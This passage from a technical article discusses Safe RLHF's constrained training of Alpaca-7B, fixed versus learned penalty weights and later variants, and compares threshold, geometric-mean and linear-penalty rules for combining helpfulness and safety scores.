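They applied the method to Alpaca-7B in three rounds, with new data each time. By human judgement, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and helpfulness also improved. These gains can't all be attributed to the constraint, because from the second round they also added prompts that had successfully attacked earlier versions of the model.

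A comparison with fixed weights tests the constraint more directly. The researchers trained on R − νC with seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Values of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than *Safe RLHF* did, as judged by GPT-4. In theory, if λ settles at some value, training with that value as a fixed weight should produce much the same model. The constraint's main benefit is then finding the weight automatically. A finer search between 1 and 5 might have narrowed the gap.

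Later methods change different parts of this design. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same alternating updates to models that also process images. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that *Safe RLHF* offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and requires the model to meet it with high probability. A model whose average cost is just below the limit can fail this requirement. Suppose the limit is zero and 400 test responses have an average cost of −0.1 with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is 0.1, so the 95% upper bound on the average is about 0.06, which is above the limit.

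A guarantee about average cost still allows safe responses to offset unsafe ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of only the mean. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and trades reward against cost during text generation.

### Near misses and gross failures

Suppose a safety score must be at least 0.8. One response meets the limit, one narrowly misses it and one fails badly. Their rewards are listed with helpfulness first:

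| Rule | Meets the limit (0.6, 0.80) | Near miss (0.9, 0.79) | Gross failure (0.9, 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.69 | **0.84** | 0.30 |
| Helpfulness if safety is at least 0.8, otherwise 0 | **0.6** | 0 | 0 |
| Helpfulness minus 40 times the shortfall in safety | **0.6** | 0.5 | −27.1 |

The geometric mean barely distinguishes 0.79 from 0.80, so the near miss wins because it is more helpful. The second rule rejects the near miss but treats it the same as the gross failure. If all of a model's responses fail, this rule does not favor 0.79 over 0.10.

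The third rule penalises both failures in proportion to their size. It is monotone and concave, but not translation invariant, because the limit stays at 0.8 when everything else shifts. The near miss gains 0.3 in helpfulness for a shortfall of 0.01, so it wins at any penalty rate below 30. For a shortfall of 0.001, the rate would have to exceed 300, and no finite rate excludes every such trade-off. The threshold rule in the grid worlds does exclude them. It compares safety first, counting it only up to the limit, and compares helpfulness only when safety is tied. This rule ranks the three responses in the same order as the table, but such a ranking is hard to express as a single number for training.

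### When a threshold is the better choice

A threshold is most useful when the limit comes from outside the training process. Suppose a drug has a maximum daily dose of 4 grams. An answer that recommends 5 grams is wrong however clear and complete it is, and being further below the limit doesn't in itself make an answer that recommends 1 gram better than one that recommends 3. A concave transform of the safety margin would keep rewarding lower doses, which could make treatment less effective. It would also let a clearer explanation make up for a slight overdose.

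When a request is dangerous, a penalty on unevenness can rank partial compliance, which scores 0.45 on both helpfulness and safety, above refusal, which scores 0 on helpfulness and 1 on safety. A threshold also handles this case, because requiring a safety score of at least 0.8 leaves refusal as the only acceptable option.

The case for a threshold is weaker when the limit is only a number on a learned scale. In *Safe RLHF*, the limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two, and −3 means nothing outside the cost model. The cost model also misclassified about 14% of test answers in the last round. Grading errors matter most close to a threshold. If a grader's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.05, an answer with a true safety of exactly 0.8 fails a limit of 0.8 half the time, and one with a true safety of 0.75 passes about 16% of the time. Raising the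 limit to 0.85 cuts that 16% to about 2%, but then 84% of the answers at exactly 0.8 fail. Under a concave transform, the same errors would change the score only slightly, so a transform is the safer choice when nobody can say what the limit should be.
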